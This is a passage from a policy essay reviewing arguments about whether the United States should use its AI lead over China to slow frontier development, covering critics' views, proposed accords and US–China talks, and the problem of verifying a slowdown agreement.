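The remaining perceptions are that China is better at turning AI into products, that its open-weight models are winning the world's users, and that AI is spreading faster through its economy. On this view, a slowdown would take away the United States' advantage at the frontier while China kept all its other advantages. Qian objects that people who make such claims often mistake plans for achievements and generalize from single examples. The low revenue of Chinese AI firms supports her objection to the claim about products. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter is little evidence about people who use ChatGPT directly, and the adoption figures in China's AI Plus plan are targets. American companies could also keep spreading their existing models during a slowdown.

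Qian shows that people exaggerate China's advantages, but that doesn't establish that a six-month lead is enough to slow down. To name a sufficient lead, a government would have to decide which safety work it wants done, such as securing model weights, estimate how long that would take, and add a margin for error. Evaluators' estimates of the actual lead range from about four to eight months, so the margin alone could be several months.

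Bauschard asks what kind of lead in AI is meant. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories and vehicles, and a high rank on a general leaderboard doesn't produce drones. He thinks a gap matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as launch a cyberattack the other can't detect. A government that took this view would track a few specific dangers, including cyber capability, which CAISI and UK AISI already measure.

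He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by worrying that AI will escape control but assuming it will obey Beijing. Amodei largely answers this in the quoted passage, where he expects Chinese projects to risk losing control and brings in military domination only for the case where they keep it.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* challenges Amodei's premise about Beijing, arguing that authoritarian rule concerns how a country treats its own people and doesn't make it a threat to others. This is a fair objection to inferring aggression from surveillance at home, but a government can still worry about a rival's military power without knowing how the rival will use it.

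### The case for spending none of it

According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, President Trump rejects slowing down because the United States is ahead of China and, in his view, has to stay ahead. Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, used similar language in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, arguing that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage.

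Recursive self-improvement is the best argument for this position. Suppose that automated research quadruples the speed of progress for any developer that achieves it, and that American developers achieve it six months before Chinese ones. In those six months they would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate. If they first spent four months of their lead on safety, they would make only eight months' worth before Chinese developers also automated research, losing four months of progress for each month of caution.

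The same acceleration would make the AI harder to control, which is why Amodei wants to limit the acceleration. Getting there first is worth much less if the winner can't control what it has built. The calculation also assumes that nothing the Americans did would change when Chinese developers got there, which ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt.

Some critics worry more about who would enforce a slowdown. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, argued that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules only rich companies can follow would protect those companies from competition. Both dangers are real, but they would exist even if China had no AI industry.

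Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, observe that almost every serious proposal to restrict American AI companies meets the objection that it would help China. They reply that rules on liability and testing can speed up adoption by making AI more trustworthy. That argument works for products that hospitals and schools buy, but it is less convincing for limits on training, which customers never see.

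Anthropic has begun to give up some of its own lead. It delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei called "very substantial". Six weeks is 12–23% of a lead of six to 12 months over China. It is probably a much larger share of any lead over American rivals, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

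### Whether a wider lead would provoke China

China's leaders might see a threat in a lead that gives the United States time to be careful. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the argument more general in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would bring decisive military power has to expect the rival to believe the same, which gives the rival a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Racing also raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and success could give too much power to whoever controls it. They conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other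 to hold back too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how such an attack might work. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate could begin by spying and covertly sabotaging training runs, then go on to cyberattacks on power supplies or physical attacks on data centres. They argue that because each side can do this, neither can safely try to dominate. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

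The threat of sabotage by a rival could slow the leader down, but only if the rival can tell when the leader has gone too far. This is harder than detecting a nuclear launch, because recursive self-improvement could speed up gradually inside data centres that are already running. The rival also has to be able to stop the project without starting a war, which is harder if the developer has several sites and can move its work between them. A state with good hackers may find it more useful to steal the model's weights than to destroy them.

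Other writers expect a wider lead to help diplomacy. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the US lead partly to give Washington leverage in negotiations. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire thinks China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. The record so far supports neither view well. Four years of chip controls led Beijing to restrict mineral exports and build up its own chip industry, but Beijing still agreed to talks on AI. None of those controls threatened China with the kind of military defeat that Katzke and Futerman have in mind.

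Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans described a race with China to superintelligence when there was little evidence that China was racing, and that such talk can help bring the race about. His case is stronger for the years up to 2024, because the signs of what Beijing and Chinese companies want have since become more mixed.

### Attempts at agreement

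In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted by Reece (2026), says that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. It asked for the ability to slow down later, which several critics of an immediate slowdown could accept. Fist and colleagues weren't sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, but they proposed 23 measures to prepare for it. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how the details of the Hugging Face attack then alarmed many more people.

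After Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and these measures concern oversight more than the speed of development.

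Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public would be at risk if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments. In November, he proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside each company, a pace of development tied to progress on safety, and limits on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety work.

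If a developer built three generations of models strictly one after another, a wait of 60–90 days for each would add up to six to nine months, about the whole lead over China. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

Congress may find it easier to widen the US lead in AI than to use it to slow down. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that after the November elections Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a Trump veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin expects this to be hard for binding safety rules, but thinks stronger export controls probably have majority support in both parties.

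Washington and Beijing announced their own talks in late September, after President Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with its next exchange by November, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange in November. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Both versions include an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

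It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. But Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) mentions no meeting.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, for example when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

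China has made broader proposals. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hopes to host in Shanghai. In these proposals, China presents American chip controls as part of the problem, whereas Amodei would keep them during any talks. The state-run Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China is unlikely to accept a limit on the speed of AI development that leaves it permanently behind.

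### What each side would have to check

Under an agreement to slow down, Washington would want to know that China had no hidden data centre training a larger model. Beijing would have the same concern about American companies, which have far more chips and often keep their best models private for months. Each would also want to know how the other used AI in its research, because a country could obey a limit on training runs and still speed up by automating that research.

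Chips are the easiest part to check because they are physical objects that few companies can make. A large cluster also needs a lot of power, and its cooling equipment shows up in satellite images.

A patient cheat could manage with a smaller cluster. At 40% of their rated speed, about 40,000 H100s could match Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 in a year:

5 × 10²⁶ / (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 40,000

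The chips needed for a secret training run would draw only 50–70 megawatts, which would make them easier to hide among ordinary data centres. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than 30 times the number such a run would need. Inspectors would have to count chips far more accurately than anyone outside China does now.

Training methods are harder still, because they are code and knowledge that a researcher can copy or memorize. A developer can use the same chips to train a model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses look much alike from outside the building. Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer at the limit can get eight times as much from the same compute after two years.

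Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of how it got from each snapshot to the next. The inspectors could rerun short stretches of training to check the record. This could reveal what happened on monitored chips, but not on chips the inspectors didn't know about. It would also expose the methods that each side most wants to keep secret.

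Company secrecy limits what even friendly inspectors can see. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi writes that neither has fully done so, partly to protect intellectual property. American and Chinese companies would give officials from the other country much less access. This is a particular problem for Amodei's waiting period. The process he most wants to slow down is among the hardest for a foreign government to observe, because inspectors would have to see which model helped with which piece of research.

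Export controls also make it harder to count chips, which an agreement to slow down would depend on. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips to an inspector would be admitting how it got them and could lose its suppliers. Chinese developers therefore have a reason to hide the chips they have as long as Washington tries to widen its lead by cutting off their supply.
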